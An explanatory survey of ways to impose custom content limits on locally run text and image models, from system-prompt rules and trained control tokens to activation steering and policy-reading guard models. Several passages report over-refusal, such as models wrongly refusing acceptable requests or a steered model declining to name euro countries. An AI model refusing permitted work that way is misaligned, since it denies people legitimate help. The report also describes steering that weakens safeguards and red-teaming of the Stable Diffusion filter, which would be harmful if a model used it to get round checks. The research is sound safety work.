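The owner of a local model can also use software to block words as the model writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software can set the probabilities of some tokens to zero. Candussio and colleagues tried this in two ways. One blocked every token related to a forbidden word in advance, and the other let the model write a word, checked it and backtracked if necessary. Gemma complied 98.5% of the time with the first method and 96.4% with the second. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the answer itself.

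Blocking words works better for a short list of slurs than for graphic violence. A writer can describe a horrible wound in ordinary words, and blocking everything that begins with "blood" would also block harmless words such as "bloodhound".

### Several rules and long conversations

Families and clubs usually have more than one rule. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) counted an average of 5.1 rules in system prompts that people had written for two public chatbot platforms, and reports that existing models struggle to enforce many rules reliably. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B written bans on topics such as alcohol and horror. With one ban, the model refused 76.7% of the requests it should have refused, but this fell to 62.0% with two bans, 51.7% with three and 44.5% with four. It wrongly refused between 10% and 14% of acceptable requests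 however many bans it had.

Rules can also overlap. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tests chatbots on questions where several of an organisation's rules apply at once. One of its examples is a company that forbids personalised medical advice but wants its chatbot to describe ingredients and nutrition. The family will have the same problem when a child asks for help with homework on the First World War, because a rule to help with schoolwork and a rule against describing injuries both apply. The parents need to write down which rule takes priority.

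Models also follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In a case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50. Eight turns later, it recommended headphones for $349. Five of the seven models in that study made this kind of error. A small model on a home computer is unlikely to do better over an adventure story that lasts all evening. The family's software could repeat the rule with each message, which would at least keep it recent in the conversation.

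### CoSA: a model trained to read a safety configuration

Developers can also train a model to obey whatever limits appear in its system prompt. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, called CoSA. The limits are written as a safety configuration, a description in ordinary language of what the model may and may not produce. One test configuration, for a game studio, resembles the family's rule but is less strict. It allows graphic fights, blood and dead bodies but excludes severed limbs. The parents could use the same format: "We allow battles, duels and peril. We do not allow descriptions of wounds, blood or dead bodies."

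The model has to learn that the same request can be acceptable under one configuration and forbidden under another. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 40,000 prompts, both harmless and risky, with the risks each raised, out of eight categories such as violence and privacy violation. They then wrote four configurations for each prompt. One allowed no risks, one allowed only some of the risks in the prompt, one allowed all of them and more, and one allowed a set that only partly matched them or didn't match at all. They used ten templates to turn these sets of allowed risks into ordinary prose.

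Next they collected several answers to each prompt and gave each an error score. The score adds a small penalty for each allowed risk in the answer, a large penalty for each forbidden risk and a medium penalty if the answer doesn't address the request. Suppose these penalties are 0.1, 3 and 1 respectively, and a child asks for a story about a duel. If the configuration forbids violence, a violent story scores 3, a refusal scores 1 and a story in which the rivals settle their dispute with a riddle scores 0. If the configuration allows violence, the violent story scores 0.1, which is better than the refusal's 1.

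The researchers made 122,000 pairs of answers, each matching an answer that contained no forbidden risk with one that had a higher error score. They first trained the model to imitate the better answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

The researchers rate each answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1 and set f to 1 if the answer obeys the configuration and −1 if it doesn't. The CoSA-Score is the average of h × f, so a fully helpful answer scores 1 if it complies and −1 if it doesn't, while a refusal scores 0. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.182, with the configuration only in its system prompt, to 0.408 after training. On configurations involving three kinds of risk held out of training (weapons, drugs and sexual content), it rose from 0.091 to 0.293, so the training also helps with unfamiliar limits,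 though somewhat less.

The percentages behind the scores matter more to someone setting a limit:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpful and compliant, familiar limits | Helpful but violating, familiar limits | Helpful and compliant, new limits | Helpful but violating, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the system prompt | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| The same, with five examples | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
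| CoSA training | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSA training, then the model checks its own answer | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Training more than doubled both the useful answers and the violations. The original model broke the rules less often largely because it refused so much, including things the configuration allowed. The CoSA-Score treats one violation as cancelling one good answer, which may be reasonable for a game studio, but a parent would probably weigh them differently. By these figures, the original model is the better choice if a violation counts for more than about nine good answers under familiar limits, or about six under new ones. The test prompts come from collections of deliberately risky requests, so both models would break the rules less often in ordinary use.

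People also judged the trained model on 200 prompts that specialists wrote for five realistic configurations. They rated 77.0% of its answers helpful and compliant, and 8.0% helpful but noncompliant. The model did worst when only part of a request was acceptable, such as a child's request for a battle scene "with all the gory bits". The training had little effect on general ability, and the model's average score on four standard tests fell from 75.2 to 74.3.

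Zhang and colleagues say that only authorised users, such as a company's safety experts, should be able to change the configuration. The model's provider would review each configuration, and other users would get a version with the configuration already fixed. At home, nobody reviews the parents' configuration, but parents can restrict editing to their own account.

### MOSAIC: a separate switch for each rule

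CoSA still depends on the model interpreting a paragraph of text correctly. In MOSAIC, Peng and colleagues replace the paragraph with control tokens. A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. A control token is an extra embedding that corresponds to no word. Each rule has a few control tokens. To switch on a rule, the software places its tokens before the user's request. The rest of the model is unchanged.

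Training adjusts only the numbers in the control tokens. When a request falls under an active rule, training makes a standard refusal more probable. For other requests, it penalises any difference between the model's predictions with and without the control tokens, which makes the model less likely to refuse simply because a rule is on.

Rules also have to work when several are active at once. When the team trained each rule's tokens separately, correct refusals fell to around 50% with two rules active and 33% with three, because one rule's tokens could mask the effect of another's. They therefore also trained on combinations of rules. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rules, they set a fixed number of examples for each combination size and divided it evenly among the combinations of that size.

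With five MOSAIC control tokens per rule, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.8% of forbidden requests under one rule and all of them under four. It wrongly refused 4.3% of acceptable requests under one rule and 1.8% under four. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material did nearly as well, refusing 98% to 99% of forbidden requests and 6% to 7% of acceptable ones. MOSAIC's practical advantages are that each rule takes up only about 20,000 numbers and that adding a rule later doesn't change the existing tokens.

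These near-perfect rates come from an easy test. Its 600 requests came from the same process as the training examples, and nobody tried to get around the rules. The five topics were addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, so the family would need to train its own tokens for graphic violence. Peng and colleagues used about 300 training requests per topic, together with unrelated ones. Among the requests the model should answer, the parents would want to include harmless ones close to the topic, such as questions about the Battle of Hastings. If they switched models, they would have to train the tokens again.

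MOSAIC's control tokens also trigger only refusals. If a child asks for a story that is too bloody, CoSA can reward a gentler version, whereas MOSAIC trains the model to refuse the whole request.

### Personalized Safety Alignment: a user profile for an image model

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, extend the same idea to image generation. Their system takes a user profile along with the prompt, so one model can apply different limits for different members of a household.

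The researchers had no large collection of real people's limits, so they invented 1,000 users. For each user, they sampled attributes such as age, religion and health, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini infer which of seven kinds of content, including violence, sexuality and self-harm, the person would reject. A language model then wrote pairs of prompts, one unsafe and one a harmless rewrite, and an image model produced a picture for each. Training favours the harmless picture if the user bans the content, even when the prompt asks for the unsafe one, and favours the picture that matches the prompt if the user allows it.

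The profile enters the image model through its cross-attention layers. The system leaves the original text branch alone and adds a second branch for the profile:

Z′ = A_text + A_user

Here A_text is the result of attending to the prompt, A_user is the result of attending to the profile, and their sum, Z′, passes to the rest of the model. Only the profile branch needs training. Each profile takes 16 kilobytes, and generation slows by about 6%.

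Lei and colleagues tested five profiles, from the permissive L1 to the restrictive L5, on Stable Diffusion XL. The table shows how many pictures automatic classifiers judged inappropriate, for the team's own unsafe prompts and for the I2P prompts used to test Safe Latent Diffusion. The last column gives an automatic rating of visual appeal.

| Profile | Inappropriate, own prompts | Inappropriate, I2P | Visual appeal |
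|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.0% | 31.2% | 5.90 |
| L1 | 39.0% | 18.3% | 6.05 |
| L2 | 32.9% | 14.1% | 5.80 |
| L3 | 29.1% | 12.1% | 5.81 |
| L4 | 15.8% | 7.4% | 5.69 |
| L5 | 9.6% | 5.1% | 5.51 |

The profiles differ, but even the most permissive one removed about a third of the inappropriate pictures on the first set of prompts. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, L1 cut the original model's rate from 50.5% to 25.6%, and L5 cut it only a little further, to 20.3%. There the system had mostly learned to reduce such pictures for all users, and it adjusted only slightly to each user's profile.

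It still matched individual profiles better than written instructions did. On Stable Diffusion XL, 68.4% of its pictures respected the user's limits, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, in which a language model rewrote each prompt to suit the user. For users absent from the training data, the figures were 65.2% and 54.4%. GPT-4.1-mini both generated the users' preferences and judged the pictures, which may have inflated the system's scores. However, the team reports good agreement between the model's judgments and those of human experts.

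The parents could give the child's account a profile that bans violence and leave their own more permissive. The list of bans would matter more than the personal attributes in the profile. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version given only the list stayed within users' limits 51.2% of the time, compared with 38.4% for one given only personal attributes and 64.3% for one given both. Inferring limits from someone's religion or health also risks stereotyping, and Lei and colleagues recommend that real systems let people choose their own settings. They would keep some prohibitions, such as the one on child sexual abuse material, outside any profile. However, a ban on "violence" is too broad for parents who don't mind a picture of a sword fight.

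### Steering the model's internal activations

An owner who has the weights can also intervene while the model is running, without retraining it or relying on its reading of a rule. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable behaviours, including refusal. Activation steering adds such a direction to the activations:

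h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original list, v is the direction (the steering vector) and α sets the strength. To find v for refusal, Lee, Padhi and colleagues paired 100 ordinary instructions with 100 openings of a refusal or a helpful answer, recorded the activations, and extracted the direction that best separated refusals from helpful answers (*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, 2024).

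Adding this vector all the time makes a model refuse everything. In one of their examples, a steered model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their solution is a second vector, which represents the topic of the request and acts as a switch:

h′ = h + f × α × v

The program compares the activations with the topic vector. If the similarity passes a threshold, f is 1 and the program applies the refusal vector. Otherwise, f is 0 and the model runs normally. The owner can adjust the threshold to make the rule stricter or looser. The owner can also combine topics, for example so that the model refuses requests about either hate speech or legal advice.

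Conditional steering raised the refusal rate of the open model Hermes 2 Pro from 19.3% to 83.3% on a set of harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which its developer had trained to refuse, refused 76.2% of the same harmful requests. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

Steering works much less well when the model should answer but leave something out, as when parents want a duel without the injuries. Candussio and colleagues tested it on their Taboo cards by pushing Gemma's activations away from the forbidden words without listing those words in the prompt. Only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, compared with 91.2% with the written instruction.

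*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads the activations without changing them. A small classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and the program rejects any next token that would take this estimate below a threshold c. In theory, the owner can calculate an upper limit on the share of otherwise safe answers that this disturbs. If every prompt has the same probability p of a safe answer, the limit is c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p, which is 2.8% when p = 0.9 and c = 0.2.

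A real classifier makes mistakes, so the team sets the threshold using a sample of safe answers. In one experiment the share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5%, but the setting used allowed the filter to interfere with up to 45% of safe answers. The classifier also needs training on examples of what its owner considers unsafe, so the family would have to judge many examples for whether they are too violent.

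A steering vector can also change behaviour unrelated to its target trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for two traits, sycophancy (flattering the user) and hallucination (making things up), on three locally run models. They fine-tuned each model on examples of the trait while adding the trait's vector to its activations, then removed the vector. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the weights should change less to produce it.

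At full strength, the hallucination vector reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. It reduced hallucination much less. Much of the safety gain may only have undone damage from the fine-tuning examples, which had made the models more compliant with harmful requests. The sycophancy vector was less predictable. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark and stayed at 48% on another, while safety improved slightly on a third. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these tests, so the usual checks would not have revealed the shift.

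Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and measured these refusals only for steering during fine-tuning. Their figures don't show what Lee's method would do, although the paper cites earlier studies in which steering a running model also weakened its safeguards.

To steer against graphic violence, the family would collect requests for gory scenes and a contrasting set of ordinary ones, extract a topic vector and connect it to the refusal vector. They would then need to test the model on the sword fights and the history homework to see whether the threshold is too strict. They should also compare its answers before and after steering on dangerous requests unrelated to violence, such as help with extreme dieting. If those refusals have weakened, the steering has damaged a safeguard the parents probably care about more than keeping gore out of the stories.

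## Output filters with adjustable thresholds and written policies

Unlike control tokens and steering vectors, an output filter doesn't depend on the model it checks, so an owner who changes models can keep it. But a filter can only withhold a gory story, not make it gentler, so the owner has to do without or try again.

### How an image checker compares a picture with a concept

Stable Diffusion's original checker uses CLIP, the model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its training gives a picture and a phrase that describes it vectors pointing in similar directions. To compare a picture's vector v with a concept's vector c, a program can compute their cosine similarity:

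similarity = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

The dot product v · c multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds up the results. |v| and |c| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and a picture's vector was (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to a concept at (1, 0) is 0.8, and its similarity to a concept at (0, 1) is 0.6. If both concepts have a threshold of 0.7, the program blocks the picture because its similarity to the first concept exceeds the threshold. Raising that threshold to 0.85 would let the picture through.

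According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), the original checker compares each picture with 20 sensitive concepts, such as "sexual" and "nude", and applies preset thresholds. In principle, an owner could add a vector for the concept "blood", but would then have to find a threshold that separates bloody pictures from other pictures, such as those of red coats.

Other checkers also turn a picture into a score. The nudity detector NudeNet gives a confidence for each thing it detects, with a default threshold of 0.6, according to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026). Q16, a more general classifier, compares the picture with two vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. Its developer started with the vectors for phrases such as "This image is positive" and adjusted them to fit a set of labelled pictures.

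### What Stable Diffusion's checker catches and misses

The original checker came with little documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues had to reverse-engineer it to find out what it covered. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, they report that it targets only sexual content, which explains why it so often misses the violent and gory images that InvokeAI warned about. They also argue that poor documentation makes it hard for users to improve a filter or understand its limits.

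The checker's scores in later tests depend heavily on the images. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a study of images from people who were trying to provoke harmful output, the checker flagged 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe. Many of the images it missed may have shown things it was not designed to catch, such as violence and harmful stereotypes. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared the checker's results on 400 generated images with the consensus of two people. The checker matched the consensus on 59.0% of the images, while a hosted moderation service matched it on 89.2%.

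Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter when most of the test images are harmless. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports an accuracy of 80.2% on 1,992 images, but 1,697 of those images were safe, so a filter that never blocked anything would have scored 85.2%.

InvokeAI's web interface has a switch for the checker under Settings. According to the 2023 manual page, the checker adds about a second per image and needs 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, so it won't run on cards with less than six gigabytes.

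A parent or teacher would want to keep the checker on for everyone. InvokeAI's *YAML Config*, the current reference for the program's configuration file, has no entry for the checker, so an administrator cannot use the file to force it on. An administrator can use the file to turn on a multi-user mode, which is off by default and requires people to log in, and to list processing steps that the program should refuse to run.

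### Why most of a filter's blocks can be wrong

The imaginary filter from the first section misses 10% of unwanted pictures and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 pictures are unwanted, it catches 18 of them and also blocks 49 harmless ones, so only about 27% of its 67 blocks are correct.

Researchers call this share precision. It depends on the miss rate m, the false positive rate f and the share of pictures that are unwanted, p:

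precision = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

If half the pictures were unwanted, the same filter's precision would be about 95%. Many published filter tests contain a large share of harmful items, so their results look much better than those an ordinary user will get.

Most of these tests report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of unwanted items that the filter catches (100% minus the miss rate):

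F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter in the example has an F1 score of 41% when 2% of the pictures are unwanted and 92% when half of them are.

The table shows what moving the threshold might do to this filter on the same 1,000 pictures.

| Setting | Miss rate | False positive rate | Unwanted pictures caught (of 20) | Harmless pictures blocked (of 980) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
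| Lenient | 30% | 1% | 14 | about 10 | 59% |
| Middle | 10% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Strict | 5% | 15% | 19 | 147 | 11% |

Going from lenient to middle catches four more unwanted pictures and blocks about 39 more harmless ones, or roughly ten for each unwanted picture caught. Going from middle to strict catches one more unwanted picture and blocks 98 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile for a primary school, but an adult who merely dislikes gore would probably turn the filter off.

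An owner can choose a threshold by running the filter on pictures they have already made and seeing what it would have blocked at each setting. This quickly shows how many harmless pictures they would lose. The miss rate is harder to measure because 1,000 pictures may contain only 20 unwanted ones, so each one the filter misses raises the estimate by five percentage points.

### Guard models that read a written policy

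The family from the previous section allows battles and duels but not wounds, blood or dead bodies. A threshold on similarity to "violence" can't express that rule well, because a duel without injuries may score as high as a picture with a small wound. The parents could instead use a guard model, which checks whether an item breaks a policy.

Only some guard models let their owners write the policy. Developers have usually trained safety classifiers on thousands of labelled examples, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy behind the labels. It has to infer the rules from the examples, and changing the rules means retraining it.

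OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an alternative. It takes a written policy and the text to judge, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. The parents could paste in their rule, add that history homework is exempt, and edit the wording whenever the guard gets something wrong. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained on policy-labelling tasks by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

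The model comes in two sizes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the download page for the larger one, lists 117 billion parameters (weights), of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and says that the model fits on a single H100, an expensive data-centre graphics card. The smaller one is the realistic choice at home, because its 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, are fewer in total than those of the 27-billion-parameter model Willison ran on a laptop. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The parents could read the raw reasoning to see why the guard blocked a story, but they should keep it off the child's screen, because OpenAI doesn't intend it for general users.

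In OpenAI's own test, the guard had to apply several policies to each item, and an item counted as correct only if every judgement was right. Both sizes of the guard beat GPT-5 with reasoning, a much larger model. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the guard can take a lot of time and computing power.

OpenAI can't recall the guard because its weights are open. The tool "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", according to *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, an announcement from ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the release. Developers can't recall an unsafe open-weight model for the same reason, but here that permanence benefits people who want limits.

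### DynaGuard and training on invented rules

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller guards, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to apply rules that users write. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not discuss religion" and "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. The team then combined these into 40,000 policies and had language models write conversations that obeyed or broke them.

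GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules best. DynaGuard has the harder task of deciding whether a conversation breaks any rule in the policy. Its training combined 40,000 of these examples with 40,000 from older safety collections. A third of the examples included written reasoning, so users can ask for either reasoning or a quick verdict.

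The team tested the guards on 543 conversations made with much closer human supervision, using rules that did not appear in training.

| Guard | F1 on user-defined rules |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1% |
| WildGuard | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (DynaGuard's starting point) | 60.7% |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B, quick verdict | 72.5% |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 73.1% |

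Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard do well on conventional safety tests, where WildGuard averages 80.0%, about the same as DynaGuard-8B. They fail here because their developers trained them on fixed categories of harm, none of which covers a rule about discounts. A family's rule about wounds is closer to those categories, so the gap might be smaller for home users.

DynaGuard can also help with the main weakness of filters, which is that they only block. Hoover and colleagues gave its explanation of each violation to another model, Ministral-8B, which then revised its answer. The share of instructions that Ministral followed rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three older guard models brought no improvement. The family's software could have the generative model rewrite a bloody story instead of showing the child a refusal.

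### Newer guards

Several groups released guards for user-written policies in 2026. *SingGuard* (2026) and *AdaGuard* (2026) both name the rules that an item breaks, which helps an owner find a badly worded rule. *SingGuard* also handles images as well as text. *AdaGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard, a popular guard, accepts a policy as context but still classifies by its own fixed categories. An owner who pastes a policy into Qwen3Guard may therefore get less control than they expect.

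*Shieldstral* (2026), from the French company Mistral, is the most practical for home use. It has three billion parameters, checks text and images, and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Mistral offers no hosted version, so users have to run it themselves.

The owner writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this picture show a wound?" The model gives a raw score to "yes" and another to "no", and the program converts them into one number between 0 and 1:

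s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the raw scores. The default is to block when s is above 0.5, but the owner can move this threshold, as with an image checker. The tool therefore combines a written policy with an adjustable threshold. gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, returns a verdict, so its owner would make it stricter by rewriting the policy.

Mistral's researchers trained Shieldstral to distinguish similar rules by pairing the same text with different questions. For example, the answer for a text that encourages arson is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to one about a related harm. Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3% on a test with categories that differed from those in training. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%, but it writes out its reasoning before answering, while Shieldstral produces a single token.

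### Whether guards follow the policy or their habits

A guard that blocks a picture of a wound may be applying the family's policy, or it may block all such pictures under any policy. To find out which, testers have to change the policy and keep the picture the same.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, PolicyShiftBench, which pairs 265 images with 28 policies in 2,000 combinations. For example, one policy allows nudity in medical or educational pictures, while a strict family policy forbids it everywhere. The team had three vision-language models record facts about each image, such as whether it contained a weapon, and took the majority answer. Fixed rules then determined from these facts whether each policy allowed the image. People who judged the images under the same policies agreed with the resulting labels 88% to 90% of the time.

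The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, tests each image under two policies, one that allows it and one that blocks it. A guard gets credit only if it answers correctly under both. Random guessing would score about 25%, while a guard that gives the same answer under both policies scores zero.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
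| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9% | 10.5% | 3.3 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 48.1% | 18.6% | 0.12 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with reasoning | 52.4% | 29.8% | 13.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

The specialised guards scored well below chance, which means they usually gave the same answer regardless of the policy. The F1 score can hide this. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, had an F1 score of 65.9% on one half of the test but an accuracy of 50.0%. Blocking every image would have given it almost exactly the same scores.

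Song and colleagues' own guard does much better because they trained it on the same kind of pair. For each image, they compared the guard's "unsafe" score under a policy that blocks it with its score under a policy that allows it:

penalty = max(0, margin − (score under blocking policy − score under allowing policy))

The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy produces a clearly higher score, so the guard can't avoid it by scoring the picture alone. Removing the penalty lowered the F1 score from 76.9% to 59.2%.

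The half of the test with unfamiliar policies is more relevant to someone who writes their own. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9% on that half, below Gemini's 78.3%, although it still handled more of the pairs correctly than Gemini did. The family can expect somewhat better results than these averages, since many models did better on violence and nudity than on categories such as privacy or brand safety. But the test policies were short and structured, and a parent's improvised paragraph may be harder to follow.

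### A real policy on ordinary posts

PolicyShiftBench deliberately uses images near the boundary between policies. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on more ordinary material from the social network Bluesky. The models applied Bluesky's content policy, which is about 3,000 words long, to 4,000 posts that the researchers had labelled. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe, close to the 2% in the worked example.

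| Model, on random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 30% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 9% | 42% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 16% | 50% | 24% |
| Mistral's general model | 22% | 88% | 35% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 7% | 96% | 13% |

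(With so few unsafe posts in the sample, one post changes recall by about four percentage points, so small differences mean little.)

The general models do follow a written policy to some extent. When given only a short definition of each label, they flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 scores by up to 25%. This suggests that the parents would benefit from writing down what they allow as well as what they forbid.

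The two specialised guards did worse than the general models from the same families. Llama Guard 4 improved when given Bluesky's policy instead of its own categories, but it still did much worse than Llama 4, the model it was built from. Training on a fixed list of harms seems to have made it harder to adapt to a different policy.

Shieldstral missed almost no unsafe posts but flagged 34% of the random Bluesky posts, and 93% of those flags were wrong. The difference in how common unsafe items are helps explain why it scored 91.3% on Mistral's test. Its figures imply a false positive rate of about 33% on the Bluesky posts. If half of those posts had been unsafe, the same error rates would have given an F1 score of about 84% instead of 13%. Mistral's test also pairs each violation with a text that describes some other harm, so it hardly measures how often the guard blocks harmless text.

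The comparison may be a little unfair to Shieldstral, which Mistral designed for a single question, not a 3,000-word policy. An owner could ask a narrower question or raise the threshold above 0.5, but should try this on their own harmless pictures and stories before relying on it.

Two capable models can also apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave the same label, but Qwen labeled some posts acceptable that Gemma labeled rude. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for supporting passages, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each dispute, and they agreed with each other only moderately more often than chance. If a policy is vague, no guard can be reliably right, and switching guards may only change how the policy is interpreted.

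The study also tested replacing the written rules with examples of past decisions. With ten typical posts for each label, Gemma 4 caught 92% of the unsafe posts instead of 67%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. It also slowed from about 49 posts a minute to 10, because it had to process all the example images each time.

### Whether a guard needs to reason

Speed matters more at home than in a data centre because the guard often shares one graphics card with the model it checks. Some guards are slow mainly because they write out their reasoning, so an owner needs to know whether the reasoning makes them more accurate.

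In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the same 127,465 conversations. One version learned to write out its reasoning before the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Their average F1 scores on public safety tests were nearly identical, at 81.35% and 81.42%. With another model, T5, the version that reasoned did worse, at 73.0% compared with 80.0%.

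Na also looked at what the reasoning does in GuardReasoner, an existing guard built to reason. When he had it generate new reasoning for the same item, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. Its internal activations pointed to the verdict near the start of the reasoning, with the same confidence as at the end. The reasoning therefore seems mostly to justify a verdict the model has already reached.

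His own guard, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and classifies text in one pass over at most 512 tokens, so a long story would have to be split into pieces. It scored 82.9% with about a hundredth of the computation used by the one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which scored 82.05%.

The difference was much larger when Na set both guards to block only 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of harmful ones and GuardReasoner 10.1%. GuardReasoner's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. In the worked example, where 20 of 1,000 items are unwanted, both guards would wrongly block about ten items, but LeanGuard would catch nine of the 20 unwanted ones and GuardReasoner two.

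However, LeanGuard uses fixed categories rather than reading a policy, and Na expects reasoning to help more with rules that combine several conditions. The evidence on written policies is mixed. DynaGuard-8B gained less than one percentage point on user-defined rules from reasoning, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B did better when Song and colleagues trained it without reasoning. But reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B, which wasn't specially trained for the task, from 18.6% to 29.8%, though it took about 100 times as long. Reasoning seems to help a general model applying an unfamiliar policy more than a guard already trained for the task.

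An owner can also combine a fast filter with a slow guard. OpenAI does this internally, using small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. At 13 seconds per picture, a reasoning model would need more than three and a half hours to check 1,000 pictures. If the imaginary filter from the table ran first, at its strict setting, it would pass on only 166 pictures, which the reasoning model could check in about 36 minutes. The fast filter should be strict because the guard can correct its false alarms but doesn't check the pictures the filter misses.

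## Classifiers built from one person's preferences

A guard model can apply a written policy, but someone has to know what the policy should be. Suppose Ruth, who has a phobia of spiders, illustrates a fantasy game with an image model on her own computer. A close-up of a tarantula would distress her, but a spider that is only a speck on a distant wall doesn't bother her, and she has never thought about whether cobwebs do. She needs a personal classifier, a filter that sorts pictures the way she would.

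Most of the evidence on how people build such filters comes from social media feeds, where the filter sorts other people's posts, and only some of it applies to Ruth.

### Three ways to build a filter

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways for people who don't program to build a classifier: labelling examples, writing rules, and describing the unwanted content to a language model.

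To label examples, Ruth would mark pictures "block" or "keep", and a program would fit a classifier to her answers. A simple version starts from v, the vector that CLIP produces for a picture:

score = σ(w · v + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in v, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the pictures she blocked score close to 1 and the ones she kept score close to 0. Ruth doesn't have to explain her choices, and she gets a fast filter with an adjustable threshold. But the classifier can learn to use any difference between the two sets of pictures. If every spider she labelled was in a dark cellar, it may block dark cellars, and she couldn't tell by reading the weights.

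Ruth also needs enough pictures of spiders. If 2% of her pictures contain one, a random batch of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. The same problem arises on social media. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) cites an estimate that hate speech makes up less than 2% of posts on Twitter. A common remedy is active learning, in which the program selects the items it is least sure of for the user to label. Ruth can also generate as many pictures of spiders as she likes, but then she has to look at the pictures she wants to avoid.

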